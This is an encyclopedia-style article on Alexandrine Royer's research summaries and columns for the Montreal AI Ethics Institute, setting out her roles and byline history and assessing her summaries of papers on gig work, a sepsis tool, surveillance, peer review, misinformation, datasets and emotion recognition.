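# Alexandrine Royer's research summaries and essays for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute

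## Royer's role at the institute and the list of what she wrote

Alexandrine Royer wrote about the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI), a Canadian non-profit, in 2020 and 2021. Most of her known work there consists of research summaries, which are short articles that restate an academic paper or report for readers outside the field. She also wrote two opinion columns and a longer guide to AI ethics for social scientists. Her subjects include gig workers in Africa, a hospital's sepsis warnings, voice assistants, the data people leave behind when they die, and the carbon footprint of computing.

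### The institute and its research summaries

Abhishek Gupta and Renjie Butalid founded MAIEI in 2018, according to Purdue University's page *The Montreal AI Ethics Institute*. Gupta, who has since died, also worked as a machine learning engineer at Microsoft during Royer's time at the institute. MAIEI describes its aim as "democratizing AI ethics literacy", meaning giving citizens and policymakers enough understanding of AI's social effects to act on them. To do this, it publishes a newsletter, a plain-language dictionary of technical terms, and the State of AI Ethics Reports, periodic collections of summaries and essays. The first report came out in June 2020, and the next four followed every three or four months, with the fifth in July 2021.

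The reports group their material by theme, with chapters on topics such as labour, privacy and misinformation. Staff and outside contributors wrote the research summaries, which are labelled "Go Deep" and run a few pages each. The digests of news articles, labelled "Go Wide", are much shorter, and Gupta wrote all of those in the January and April 2021 volumes. Royer's contributions to those two volumes are all research summaries.

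The layout of the research summaries changed soon after she began. Her earliest dated piece, *Research summary: Bring the People Back In* (September 2020), opens with a one-paragraph "mini-summary" and then goes through the paper again at greater length. *Repairing Innovation* (2020), from two months later, opens with a single sentence under the word "Overview" instead of the mini-summary. The main points of the original paper follow, with a link to the paper at the end.

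When Royer added her own comments, they usually came in the last paragraph, and how clearly she marked them as hers varied. In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020), her summary of a paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, she was clearly giving her own view when she wrote that "missing in the authors' argument is the environmental impact" of automated systems. At the end of "Bring the People Back In" she called the paper's research questions "a good start" and added that, in the history of science, data gathering has often exploited minorities. At the end of "Repairing Innovation" she called for proper pay for the new expertise that hospital staff need when an AI tool arrives, but the wording leaves it open whether the demand is hers or comes from the report she was summarizing.

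### Her roles, from bylines and team pages

In September 2020 MAIEI introduced Royer to readers as "our researcher" and said she worked at The Foundation for Genocide Education, which promotes teaching about genocide in schools. Dated entries on MAIEI's *Research Summaries* page show the same description in November, in December and on 12 January 2021. The team page of MAIEI's *State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* already gives her title as Educational Program Manager, and the web bylines on MAIEI's *Labour* page began using that title on 1 February. The title suggests that she worked on teaching programs, but neither the bylines nor the team pages list her duties.

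She kept that title on the team page of MAIEI's *State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (April 2021) and in a MAIEI byline of 19 April 2021. In MAIEI's July 2021 report, she is instead listed among ten contributors whom the institute thanked. Victoria Heath, Muriam Fancy and Shannon Egan also moved from the April team page to this list. Royer is not among the contributors listed in MAIEI's *State of AI Ethics Report, Volume 6* (February 2022).

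The outlook Royer brought to this work is clearest in *The Short Anthropological Guide to the Study of Ethical AI* (October 2020). She wrote it for readers new to the field, with social scientists who find the vocabulary of AI hard to follow in mind. The first half covers privacy, algorithmic discrimination and the power of the large technology companies. In it, she discusses a proposal by the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth that engineers should build values such as fairness and privacy into algorithms. She argues that this can be only part of the solution, because society must first decide what the values mean, and they are often ambiguous or in conflict. One of her examples concerns differential privacy, a statistical method which ensures that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the published result. The method does not protect a secret that many people's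 data reveal together. When the fitness company Strava published maps of its users' exercise, soldiers' jogging routes revealed the locations of undisclosed military bases. The second half turns to anthropology, which Royer describes as "dedicated to the very notion of what it means to be human", and to what researchers learn by observing the people who design and use AI systems. Its headings include culturally sensitive AI, the digital divide, the collection and ownership of data, and AI in labour and medicine.

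### The pieces under her name

Royer's name appears on at least fifteen research summaries, two columns and the guide. She is listed on the contents pages of the January 2021 report as the author of seven of its 28 research summaries, more than any other contributor and one more than Gupta, who came second. She wrote six of the 31 in the April 2021 report, one fewer than Gupta. Two other summaries, of the Acemoglu and Restrepo paper and of an article on Google Maps, have web versions signed by her but are not among those thirteen.

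Most of the exact dates come from the institute's website, including its listing for the summary on emotion in AI systems and its *Articles* page for the second column. For seven summaries, the table gives "by" and the month of the report that included them. A summary may be months older than its report. For example, MAIEI posted "Bring the People Back In" in September 2020, left it out of the October report and included it in the January one.

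| Date | Title | Original authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2020 | Bring the People Back In | Emily Denton, Alex Hanna, Razvan Amironesi, Andrew Smart, Hilary Nicole, Morgan Klaus Scheuerman | How researchers create benchmark datasets for machine learning |
| 10 October 2020 | The Short Anthropological Guide to the Study of Ethical AI | Royer's own guide | AI ethics and anthropology |
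| 10 November 2020 | Repairing Innovation | Madeleine Clare Elish, Elizabeth Anne Watkins | A sepsis-warning tool in a hospital |
| 24 November 2020 | Between a Rock and a Hard Place | Mohammad Amir Anwar, Mark Graham | Gig work in Africa |
| 8 December 2020 | The Wrong Kind of AI? | Daron Acemoglu, Pascual Restrepo | Automation and the demand for labour |
| By January 2021 | Aging in an Era of Fake News | Nadia M. Brashier, Daniel L. Schacter | Older adults and misinformation |
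| By January 2021 | The Political Power of Platforms | Natali Helberger | Misinformation rules and platforms' power over opinion |
| By January 2021 | Lanfrica | Chris C. Emezue, Bonaventure F.P. Dossou | Records of machine translation research on African languages |
| 12 January 2021 | "I Don't Want Someone to Watch Me While I'm Working" | Luke Stark, Amanda Stanhaus, Denise L. Anthony | Gender and views of facial recognition at work |
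| 12 January 2021 | The Ethics of Emotion in AI Systems | Luke Stark, Jesse Hoey | Emotion in AI systems |
| 1 February 2021 | Theorizing Femininity in AI | Daniel M. Sutko | Feminized voice assistants |
| 22 February 2021 | The Artificiality of AI | Royer's own column | Software that manages workers |
| By April 2021 | The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development | Alan Chan, Chinasa T. Okolo, Zachary Terner, Angelina Wang | Unequal participation in AI development across the world |
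| By April 2021 | Unprofessional Peer Reviews Disproportionately Harm Underrepresented Groups in STEM | Nyssa J. Silbiger, Amber D. Stubler | Hostile reviews in science |
| By April 2021 | Post-Mortem Privacy 2.0 | Edina Harbinja | Privacy after death |
| By April 2021 | Green Algorithms | Loïc Lannelongue, Jason Grealey, Michael Inouye | The carbon footprint of computation |
| 5 April 2021 | The AI Junkyard | Royer's own column | The life cycle of AI systems |
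| 19 April 2021 | One Map to Rule Them All? | Scott McQuire | Google Maps |

Royer's columns were published differently from her summaries. *The Artificiality of AI* (2021) went up on the institute's website in February, but the April report had no section for staff opinion of this kind. Gupta explained in the July report that readers had asked to hear more of what the institute's staff and community thought. That report's new opening chapter, "What we're thinking", reprints "The AI Junkyard" as the only piece under the heading "Anthropology of AI Ethics" but does not include the February column.

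### Whose words, and whose choice of papers

The list is probably incomplete. MAIEI did not name the writers of the research summaries on the contents pages of *The State of AI Ethics October 2020* or of the July 2021 report. Royer was on the October team page and had already published a summary on the website, so that volume may include her work. She certainly wrote "The AI Junkyard" and "One Map to Rule Them All?" in the July report, since the first has her name above the text and she signed the second on the website. Any other title in these two volumes can be attributed to her only if she has a byline in the body of the report or on the web version.

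A matching title is not enough to attribute a summary to Royer, because the institute sometimes covered the same paper twice. An earlier MAIEI listing includes a summary of "The Wrong Kind of AI?" dated 16 March 2020, six months before Royer's first known byline. Her summary of the paper appeared that December. The headings differ by one letter, "Labor" in March and "Labour" in December, so someone searching by title could easily credit her with the wrong text.

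Even a signed summary may contain more than one person's words. According to a note in each report from October 2020 to July 2021, the texts combine the original material with insights from MAIEI's research staff. The note does not name the staff or mark their additions, so a judgment in the report version of a summary could come from the paper, Royer or a colleague. Her other writing sometimes helps identify the source. In her summary of Acemoglu and Restrepo, the account of the debate begins with Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings about the end of humanity. The introduction to her guide, two months older, also cites Hawking's warning, and in "The AI Junkyard" she complained of "alarmist views" of AI. The opening of that summary therefore looks like her own framing, though the resemblance does not prove it.

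Neither the bylines nor the front matter of the reports shows whether Royer proposed the papers she summarized, took them from a common list or received them from Gupta. Gupta's introduction to the October 2020 report describes the volume as the team's attempt at "curating what we found to be the most insightful", which suggests that the team decided together what to include. The March 2020 summary also shows that the institute had noticed the Acemoglu and Restrepo paper before Royer came to it.

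The institute had its own reasons to look beyond the West, so Royer's summaries on African gig work, African languages and global inclusion were not necessarily a personal program. In a foreword to the October 2020 report, Danit Gal, then a technology adviser at the United Nations, criticized MAIEI's reports, along with most AI ethics initiatives, as "mostly Western-focused". Gupta made a similar complaint about the field in the same volume. The January 2021 report included four research summaries dealing with Africa or the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania). Royer wrote two of them, Gupta wrote one, and Falaah Arif Khan, the institute's artist in residence, wrote the fourth.

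Royer's original pieces are better evidence of her own interests than her summaries are. The guide has sections on labour, medicine, data collection and the digital divide, and she finished it before most of the summaries on those subjects appeared. In "The AI Junkyard" she cited Edina Harbinja's work on privacy after death, the subject of one of her summaries, in her own argument about what companies do with data when a service closes.

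## The field studies, surveys and psychological research she summarized

Royer summarized five works on people's experiences, attitudes and behaviour, covering hospital staff with a new warning tool, African freelancers, American views of facial recognition at work, scientists who received hostile reviews, and older adults who share false news. Her summaries of the gig work and peer review papers keep the central findings but leave out caveats that affect how reliable those findings are. She was more careful with the hospital study, keeping the main doubt about whether the tool itself had helped patients.

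### The nurses who made a sepsis tool work

Sepsis is a deadly complication of infection. Doctors can treat it but often struggle to recognize it early, when treatment works best. According to Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University in North Carolina, the leaders of Duke's health system brought together statisticians, data scientists, engineers and clinicians in 2016 to improve detection. The team built Sepsis Watch, which uses deep learning (software that learns patterns from large amounts of data) to estimate a patient's risk. Sendak's team noted that hospitals had very rarely succeeded in making machine learning part of routine care. According to PS News (2023), an Australian news site, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish and her co-author Elizabeth Anne Watkins spent two years studying what it took to do this at Duke.

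Royer described the procedure in her summary of their report. When a patient enters the emergency department, the software processes their health record, and an iPad app shows whether the risk is high. A rapid response nurse monitors the app and passes each warning to the doctor in charge of the patient. The doctor decides whether to begin treatment, and staff then track the treatment in the app until it is complete.

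The nurse's call to the doctor caused most of the difficulty. The nurses responded only to the app and did not see the patients. The software could show that a patient was at risk but not why, so nurses had to pass on warnings without an explanation. The calls also reversed the usual hierarchy, since nurses were bringing possible diagnoses to doctors. Hospital managers regarded the emergency department as the natural place to catch sepsis, but many of its doctors did not consider the disease a priority there and complained that the tool restricted their professional judgment.

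Elish and Watkins use the term "repair work" for what staff did to mend the working relationships that the new technology had disrupted. The nurses had to develop a way of communicating with doctors they were interrupting. They drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules, according to Data & Society's page for *Disruption and Repair*, a talk in which Elish interviewed two Duke staff members. They also looked for ways to ensure that doctors followed up on warnings without annoying them with reminders. Other parts of the job were more formal, such as designing communication protocols and creating training materials. Data & Society, the research institute that published the study, calls the nurses' contribution "often hidden and undervalued" in its abstract of the report.

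Fieldwork suits this subject because measuring the software's accuracy would not reveal any of that effort. The fieldwork is much weaker evidence that the tool saved lives. Hospital managers told the researchers that care for sepsis patients had "dramatically improved", but Elish and Watkins wondered whether the nurses' calls had caused the improvement by keeping sepsis in doctors' minds. To separate the software's effect from that of the calls, a hospital would need to compare nurses' reminders alone with reminders prompted by the software. Royer reported this doubt and said the pilot's results would not appear until the following year.

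She opened her summary with the physician Eric Topol's claim that AI will give hospital workers the "gift of time", and returned to it at the end to point out that any time the doctors gained had meant new responsibilities for the nurses. She gave less attention to gender, referring only briefly to the "often gendered" power dynamics of hospitals, though the abstract quotes a passage in which Elish and Watkins argue that the AI field values "typically elite and masculine forms of work", such as theory and design, over the daily labour of making a system function.

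### Freelancers in five African countries

The World Bank and the Rockefeller Foundation have promoted online freelancing as a source of jobs for Africa, arguing largely that it lets people work whenever and wherever they want. Anwar and Graham (2020), in *Between a rock and a hard place*, challenged that argument with interviews of 65 workers on Upwork, a platform where freelancers bid for jobs from clients around the world. The interviews, with workers in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Uganda, lasted between 31 and 116 minutes each. Anwar and Graham also held two group discussions in Nigeria with twelve participants in all. The interviews took place over 17 months, from July 2016 to November 2017, though Royer, like the paper's abstract, called this a four-year study.

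Anwar and Graham argue that anyone judging the quality of these jobs has to consider precarity and vulnerability together with the freedom and flexibility that promoters speak of.

The promoters use "freedom" to mean choosing one's own clients, tasks, hours and place of work. The interviews partly support their claim, mainly because of the money. Most of the workers earned more than they could locally. Abaeze, a Nigerian geography graduate, had made over $2,500 in five months, which matched or exceeded entry-level graduate pay at some large companies in Nigeria. Some call centre agents there earned a quarter as much. But Kufuo, a designer in Ghana who had doubled his previous income, said he would "rather pay for the internet and go hungry" than deliver late, and had several times lived on bread and Coca-Cola. Anwar and Graham also object that this is only individual freedom. None of the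 65 workers belonged to a trade union, and the platform's software controlled much of how they found and did their work.

For a company, flexibility can mean hiring people quickly and dropping them when demand falls, while for a worker it can mean control over when, where and how fast to work. Most of those interviewed were happy with the control they had, but those who could negotiate their hours were mainly educated workers who came from better-off families and had kept high ratings. Even these workers gained little from negotiating. Ben, an experienced virtual assistant in Kenya, cancelled a contract twice because his client refused him a raise. The client rehired him both times, and Ben ended up with an extra half-dollar an hour. Timmy, a mother in South Africa, could choose her hours only around her children and the housework, so she worked from two in the afternoon until ten at night.

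Precarity is the insecurity that comes from short contracts and too many people competing for them. Anwar and Graham take the idea from Guy Standing's account of a "precariat", a new class of workers without job security, but also cite critics who point out that insecure work has long been normal in Africa. Pat, in South Africa, had a long-term job with a French client and woke up one day to find it cancelled. Almost all the workers had lost work to a lower bid. Noah answered questions sent in by users of a mobile app and earned one dollar for every 50 answers, which could take him two hours.

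The paper defines vulnerability as having no acceptable alternative to putting up with abuse. Its clearest evidence is unpaid work. Ozigbodi, an editor in Ghana, spent more than 40 hours on a book for a fee of $400 and was still owed half when the paper came out. Kenyangi, in Uganda, finished three-quarters of a set of film subtitles, missed the deadline and received nothing, although the client kept her work. Upwork also captured workers' screens every ten minutes to check that they were working. Workers commonly put in 60-hour weeks, often at night because North American clients posted jobs then, and one man said he had developed migraines.

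Royer (2020), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, covered all four terms but gave the harms more room than the benefits. The paper reports that a majority of workers earned more than they would locally, but she wrote that "several workers" had mentioned better pay, and immediately added that the money went on faster internet. She reported that only educated and wealthier workers could adapt their schedules, but left out that most of the sample liked their working arrangements. She also omitted the authors' observation that platform work, though insecure in absolute terms, might be less insecure than local jobs.

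In one sentence, Royer misrepresented the paper in the opposite direction by stating as fact that gig jobs in Africa "constitute an entry point into standardized employment". Anwar and Graham attribute that view to the World Bank and argue against it in much of their article.

Royer ended by calling on governments inside and outside Africa to regulate the platforms, and warned of "a global digital underclass". She took the demand for regulation from the paper but left out its proposals to have platforms certified by the Fairwork Foundation, which sets standards for gig work, and to help unions organize through the social media groups that freelancers already use. All the workers in the group discussions supported a union, though they were unsure what one for remote workers would look like.

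Interviews like these are good evidence of how unpaid work or constant monitoring affects a person, but they cannot show how many freelancers have the same experience. Anwar and Graham call their results "indicative and not representative", but Royer's summary omits this warning. Many of the people in their sample had done well, and 40 of the 65 had earned more than $1,000 on the platform. In July 2019, about 123,000 Africans had searchable Upwork profiles, and only around 6% of the Africans registered there had ever earned even a dollar. Royer told readers that winning a first job could be "long and arduous", but not that most people who signed up had never got one.

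The market may also have changed a good deal since the interviews in 2016 and 2017. Of the 65 workers, 28 mainly did clerical jobs such as transcription and data entry, and another 14 did writing or translation. AI systems can now do many of these tasks cheaply, so the pay that Abaeze and others reported is a poor guide to what a newcomer could expect today.

### Surveys on surveillance and hostile peer review

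Royer summarized a December 2019 paper by Luke Stark, Amanda Stanhaus and Denise L. Anthony on attitudes to workplace cameras with facial recognition in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics January 2021* (2021). By her account, they analyzed a 2015 survey in which the Pew Research Center asked 461 American adults about such cameras, and found that women were 49% less likely than employed men to consider them acceptable. Yet men and women did not differ significantly in how likely they were to say that they did not want to be watched at work.

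The 49% is easy to misread. Researchers commonly analyze yes-or-no answers with logistic regression, which compares odds instead of percentages. If Stark and his co-authors used it, and 60% of men accepted the cameras, then about 43% of women did. A reader who took "49% less likely" literally would expect about 31%. Royer did not give the underlying percentages, so her readers could not tell how large the gap was.

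To explain why women might object more, Royer cited research on their greater awareness of being watched by men, and the authors' point that managers, who would control the cameras, are more often male. The survey could not test either explanation because its scenario concerned theft, it had no questions about harassment, and it did not record occupations. Royer explained these limits clearly and called them "a considerable failing". She also reported that the survey offered no category for non-binary people and came before the #MeToo movement, which encouraged many women to speak publicly about sexual harassment.

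She was less cautious in applying the results. Her summary begins and ends with the monitoring of people working from home during the pandemic, and mentions growing business at two technology companies, in Calgary and San Francisco. She then urged lawmakers to regulate workplace surveillance, a subject she returned to in her February column on algorithmic management. But people's views of cameras installed to catch thieves in 2015 are weak evidence about software on home computers in 2020. An attitude survey also measures what people would accept, not whether surveillance has harmed them.

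Royer also summarized a survey by Silbiger and Stubler (2019), *Unprofessional peer reviews disproportionately harm underrepresented groups in STEM*. The study is not about AI, but the institute included her summary in the fairness and justice chapter of its April 2021 report. Between February and May 2019, 1,106 scientists from 46 countries answered an anonymous questionnaire about peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before a journal publishes it. Silbiger and Stubler defined a comment as unprofessional if it lacked constructive criticism, attacked the author instead of the work, relied on personal opinion instead of evidence, or was cruel.

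About 58% of the respondents had received such a comment, and the four groups compared were about equally likely to have received one. The groups differed in how people said it had affected them. Silbiger and Stubler asked respondents to rate from 1 to 5 how much the reviews had made them doubt their scientific ability. The table gives the estimated chance that a member of each group would choose 1, meaning no doubt at all. Under the study's statistical model, the range beside each estimate has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

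| Group | Chance of reporting no self-doubt | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 40% | 34–47% |
| Men of colour | 30% | 20–41% |
| Women and non-binary people of colour | 23% | 16–31% |
| White women and white non-binary people | 20% | 16–23% |

White men clearly differed from both groups of women and non-binary people. The evidence that they differed from men of colour is weaker because the two groups' ranges overlap. Answers about careers followed a different pattern, in which women and non-binary people of colour were the most likely to report that the reviews had greatly delayed their advancement, with a 20% chance of choosing the highest score.

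Royer's summary in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's report gives the overall totals but none of these group figures. She correctly wrote that white men were the least likely to say the reviews had greatly reduced their output, but she did not mention that the difference from men of colour was not statistically significant. She also wrote that the groups with the most self-doubt "confronted the highest delays in productivity", although the respondents had only reported delays. Silbiger and Stubler did not count publications, and they acknowledged that they could not show that the reviews caused lower productivity. Their title could cause the same confusion, because "harm" there means perceived harm.

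The authors listed several weaknesses in their design. Royer mentioned two of them, the English-only questionnaire and the varying time since people had received their reviews. She omitted two more important ones. The first is that scientists with no bad experiences may have been less inclined to respond, which would make 58% too high as an estimate for scientists in general. *Quantifying professionalism in peer review*, a later study of reviewers' comments, also describes the sample as self-selecting. The second is that respondents stated their gender and race before answering anything else, which might have led some to answer in line with stereotypes about their group. That could have affected the paper's main result, the comparison between groups.

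Royer relayed five recommendations from Silbiger and Stubler, among them that journals should penalize unprofessional reviewers and that editors should stop abusive comments from reaching authors. She ended with a broader criticism, connecting biased reviewing with researchers who cite one another to raise their standing and with the failure of many published results to hold up when others repeat the work. She concluded that peer review may penalize good science and reward bad science. The survey cannot support that claim because it did not examine whether journals accepted or rejected the papers.

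### Why older adults share false news

Nadia M. Brashier and Daniel L. Schacter reviewed existing psychological research to explain why older Americans share so much false news. Royer opened her summary with figures from the 2016 US election, when older adults had the most fake news in their Twitter feeds and people over 50 were heavily overrepresented among those who shared the most of it. According to *A systematic review on fake news research*, Guess and colleagues found in 2019 that Facebook users over 65 had shared nearly seven times as many articles from fake news sites during the 2016 campaign as those aged 18 to 29. The difference remained after they accounted for education and political views.

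Royer presented the Twitter figures as confirming the popular belief that older people are the first to "fall for" false news. But much of the review, as she described it, gives reasons to distinguish seeing or sharing a story from believing it. In one study, older adults were better than younger ones at telling true headlines from false ones, apparently because they could draw on a lifetime of knowledge. Brashier and Schacter therefore reject general mental decline as a sufficient explanation.

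Their alternative begins with repetition, which makes a statement easier to process. People of all ages tend to mistake that ease for truth. Older adults are also more likely to forget where they read something and whether anyone had checked it. A correction can therefore backfire, because the false claim becomes more familiar while they forget the warning attached to it. In an experiment by Skurnik and colleagues, older adults who had repeatedly seen statements marked as false later tended to judge them true.

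Older adults may also assume that what a friend posts is accurate, because people's social circles shrink and their trust in others grows as they age. Some may care more about passing on a moral message than about whether each detail is correct. Many were also new to social media, which 40% of Americans over 65 used, up from 8% less than a decade earlier. Brashier and Schacter therefore suggest that older readers may remember a remark about a speaker's general honesty longer than a "false" label on each claim.

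Royer wrote that older adults "do not purposefully intend to share false information", citing a study in which they described themselves as less willing to share fake news than younger people did. Brashier and Schacter suggest that the gap between these answers and actual behaviour may come from a poor understanding of what sharing does on a platform. People could also be describing themselves generously, and self-reports alone cannot show which explanation is right.

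Later research makes the account of memory less certain. *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure*, a 2024 study, tested the prediction that repetition would damage older adults' memory more than younger adults'. In most conditions, the two groups remembered about equally well overall. The older participants were less precise about which topics had included a corrected story. Remembering a correction also helped them less when they had to recall the facts unaided, but this difference disappeared when they only had to recognize the right information. Other studies disagree about whether age matters much. *One Dose Is Not Enough*, a 2023 paper on COVID-19 misinformation, describes the evidence on age as "particularly conflicting" and cites research that found only a weak link in four of five countries.

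Royer ended by recommending "more tailored strategies" against misinformation, suited to the reasons older adults go online. The 2024 results suggest that one such strategy is to repeat a correction whenever the false claim reappears, so that readers do not have to remember the correction.

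## The critical, conceptual and legal papers she summarized

Seven other works Royer summarized either argue mainly from concepts, history or law, or propose something new to build. She generally reported their criticisms of the AI industry accurately but tended to leave out passages where authors qualified their own arguments. Her most useful addition was on emotion recognition, where she drew openly on her training as an anthropologist.

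### Who makes the data and who is included

Machine learning researchers compare systems by testing them on benchmark datasets, shared collections of examples with known answers. When a system works badly for women or people of colour, engineers often add more examples from that group. In *Bringing the People Back In* (2020), Denton, Hanna and colleagues argue that this overlooks the people who made the dataset and the choices they built into it.

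They begin by describing datasets as infrastructure, which people depend on and stop noticing. A dataset's labels determine which categories a system can learn. Researchers treat a higher score on a famous benchmark as progress, so the benchmark influences what they work on next. They also use it much as biologists use the fruit fly, as a convenient stand-in for something more complicated, and companies then build products on methods developed with it. By then, most users have forgotten how many subjective decisions went into the data and regard it as neutral.

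Denton and colleagues propose recovering those decisions through a "genealogy" of datasets. They take the term from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who used it for tracing how a practice came to seem natural. They would read the documentation, interview the creators, study who cites whom and observe work in computer science labs. They want outsiders to be able to see and challenge the choices.

In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's January 2021 report, Royer repeated Denton and colleagues' four research questions almost word for word but said little about how they would answer them. She also strengthened their criticism by writing that adjusting algorithms for fairness had "prevented" data scientists from questioning the data. Denton and colleagues wrote only that the history of datasets had attracted comparatively little attention, and they acknowledged that balanced representation plays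 "a non-trivial role" in meeting technical definitions of fairness. Royer also presented Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman whose cancer cells researchers took in 1951 without her knowledge, as an example of a benchmark's history, whereas the paper uses Lacks as an analogy for the unequal power between scientists and the people they study.

An engineer could object that knowing a dataset's history does not repair a system that is failing people now. *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (Chan, Okolo and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which image software recognized grooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan less accurately than American grooms. More wedding photographs from those countries would probably help. Denton and colleagues answer that collecting more data can increase surveillance of people who are already heavily surveilled. That is a good reason for caution with images of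 migrants' faces, for example, but a weaker one with wedding photographs.

Their paper was a research plan, so it had no findings. *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey that Denton and Hanna wrote with other researchers later in 2020, gives a more concrete reason to distrust benchmarks. Models can score well by exploiting accidental patterns in a dataset, without mastering the task.

Chan and colleagues accept that unrepresentative data causes harm but doubt that including more people will change who controls AI. They cite a ranking of countries by papers at two leading machine learning conferences in 2020. The highest-ranked country in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia was Vietnam, at 27th.

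Chan and colleagues then examine two ways companies have involved the Global South. Data labellers tag images, video or audio so that software can learn from them. Labellers at Samasource earned around $8 a day, while the company made $19 million in 2019. Chan and colleagues concede that $8 may be a living wage in some places, but object that labelling teaches no meaningful technical skills and offers no route to a better job. Corporate research labs offer more skilled work, but few people in poorer countries get it. Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had 62 AI labs between them. Although 68% of these labs were outside the United States, 68% of the lab staff worked inside it. Only four of the labs were in Africa.

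Chan and colleagues therefore want poorer countries to develop their own AI industries. Their model is import substitution, in which a state protects and subsidizes new industries until they can compete abroad, as South Korea did with electronics and steel. A government could fund AI education and local developers, and limit how much foreign companies profit from AI in the country.

Chan and colleagues admit that import substitution can fail. They explain that it depends on skilled workers, careful management of foreign currency and a capable state, and that a country without them may even lose industry it already has. Royer, in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's April 2021 report, called the South Korean policy "an exemplar model" and omitted the warning. She also left out the four authors' acknowledgement that they had all studied and worked at North American institutions, which is relevant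 because the paper is about who gets to lead.

Royer ended her summary with the poet Audre Lorde's line that "the master's tools will never dismantle the master's house". Royer added the quotation herself, and it fits awkwardly with a proposal for poorer countries to build the same kind of industry and share in its profits.

She also named Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, as a place where labelling companies find low-wage workers in the Global South. Chan and colleagues report that less than 2% of its workers come from the Global South, but also that the vast majority live in the United States and India. The 2% figure must therefore exclude India, even though they count India's research labs as part of the Global South. If India is included, Royer's description is more accurate than theirs.

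Emezue and Dossou (2020), in *Lanfrica*, describe an online catalogue meant to help African researchers build on one another's work. It lists papers, authors, test data and scores for each African language. Without it, a researcher who wants to build software to translate between French and Fon, a West African language, usually starts afresh and has nothing to compare the new system against. Others may already have built such software, but finding them and obtaining their results takes too much effort. Anyone can submit a project to the catalogue or recommend a researcher for the team to contact.

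The idea grew out of work with Masakhane, a network of language researchers with 144 participants from 17 African countries and two outside Africa. Chan and colleagues quote Masakhane's refusal to support "shallow engagement of Africans as only data generators or consumers". Lanfrica fits that principle because the researchers themselves supply and use the entries.

The standard measure, BLEU, rates how closely a machine's translation matches a human one, so the listed scores are hard to compare if the systems translated different texts. Emezue and Dossou planned to link to public test data, which would solve the problem only where researchers had shared theirs. The catalogue does not address two other obstacles they list: a shortage of resources for African languages and Africans' doubts that those languages will be a major means of communication in future.

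The paper was written before the website launched, so its evidence was a preliminary survey in which researchers said they expected the site to be useful. Royer made clear that the site had not yet launched. She added that Google Translate covered only 13 African languages and that voice assistants did not support Lingala, Oromo or Swahili. Google Translate has since added more African languages, including Lingala and Oromo in 2022 and Fon in 2024.

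### How systems classify people

Sutko examines why companies gave voice assistants such as Siri, Alexa and Cortana a feminine character. He compares them with two stories in which a man falls in love with a female version of the latest communication technology. In the Victorian novel *Tomorrow's Eve*, an inventor builds an android for a lovelorn aristocrat, and in the 2013 film *Her*, a lonely man begins a relationship with his virtual assistant. Sutko argues that femininity makes a new technology feel familiar, and that the technology in turn makes a particular idea of women's work seem natural. An assistant that arranges calendars and never refuses fits the stereotype of a woman who exists to meet other people's needs. The stories also treat women's bodies as replaceable. In *Theorizing Femininity in AI*, Royer (2021) quoted Sutko's description of the ideal AI as, among other things, "helpful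 but not willful, smart but not overly so".

Two works of fiction cannot establish why companies chose these voices. Companies may simply have found that customers preferred them. Royer's summary opens with a more direct connection. Microsoft named its assistant after Cortana, a female AI character in its 2001 game *Halo*. Sutko also notes that telephone companies once hired women as operators because people considered good manners and attention to detail female traits. This history could help explain customers' preferences, but it does not show whether using Siri changes how anyone treats women. Royer also gave no evidence for her claim that voice interfaces "will impact human cognition and communication".

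Sutko suggests measures such as gender-neutral voices and letting users choose a voice as a starting point. In 2021, Apple stopped setting a default voice for Siri in English and began asking users to pick one.

Luke Stark and Jesse Hoey examined software said to recognize emotions. According to Royer in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's April 2021 report, they mainly argue that psychologists and philosophers disagree about what an emotion is, so a designer has to choose a theory before deciding what to measure. The table shows how that choice changes what the designer can claim about a system.

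| Approach | What an emotion is | What a system could claim to do |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential theories | A conscious feeling, closely tied to the body | Detect a feeling from signals such as heart rate |
| Evaluative theories | A judgment about something | Work out what a person is reacting to and how they judge it |
| Basic emotion theory | An innate response with the same bodily signs in everyone | Read the emotion from a face or voice |
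| BayesAct, a model based on sociology | A response shaped by a culture's norms | Predict which emotion suits a situation |

Most commercial emotion recognition products use basic emotion theory, which the psychologist Paul Ekman developed in the 1970s. Its critics consider it too simple, but it suits engineers because a camera can record a person's face but not their judgments. A product may therefore detect a smile correctly but mislabel the person as happy.

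Royer added an objection "from my own anthropological background", one of the few places in these summaries where she clearly separated her view from the authors'. She wrote that decades of fieldwork had shown that emotions differ between cultures, so a universal code for reading faces will misread people. (She warned against imposing a "heterogeneous" view of human experience, but must have meant a homogeneous one.) She also suggested that people may learn to display the emotions a system expects, which would make the software seem to grow more accurate. She framed this with *Frankenstein* and a closing warning of "terrifying monsters", though the harms she described were more ordinary, such as profiling and manipulation by companies.

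A carmaker can build a useful detector of tired drivers without settling what emotions are, because it can check the warnings against drivers who fall asleep. A developer might defend software that judges emotions on the same grounds, but there is no comparable way to check a verdict that a job applicant lacks enthusiasm.

European law now reflects some of these concerns. Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble cites doubts about the science, including that people express emotions differently across cultures, a point Royer also made. Under the Act, software counts as emotion recognition only if it infers an emotion, such as happiness from a smile, rather than merely detecting the expression. Tiredness and pain do not count as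 emotions. Companies may still use emotion recognition in other settings, such as shops, but the Act classes it as high-risk and requires them to tell the people exposed to it.

### Platforms' power over opinion

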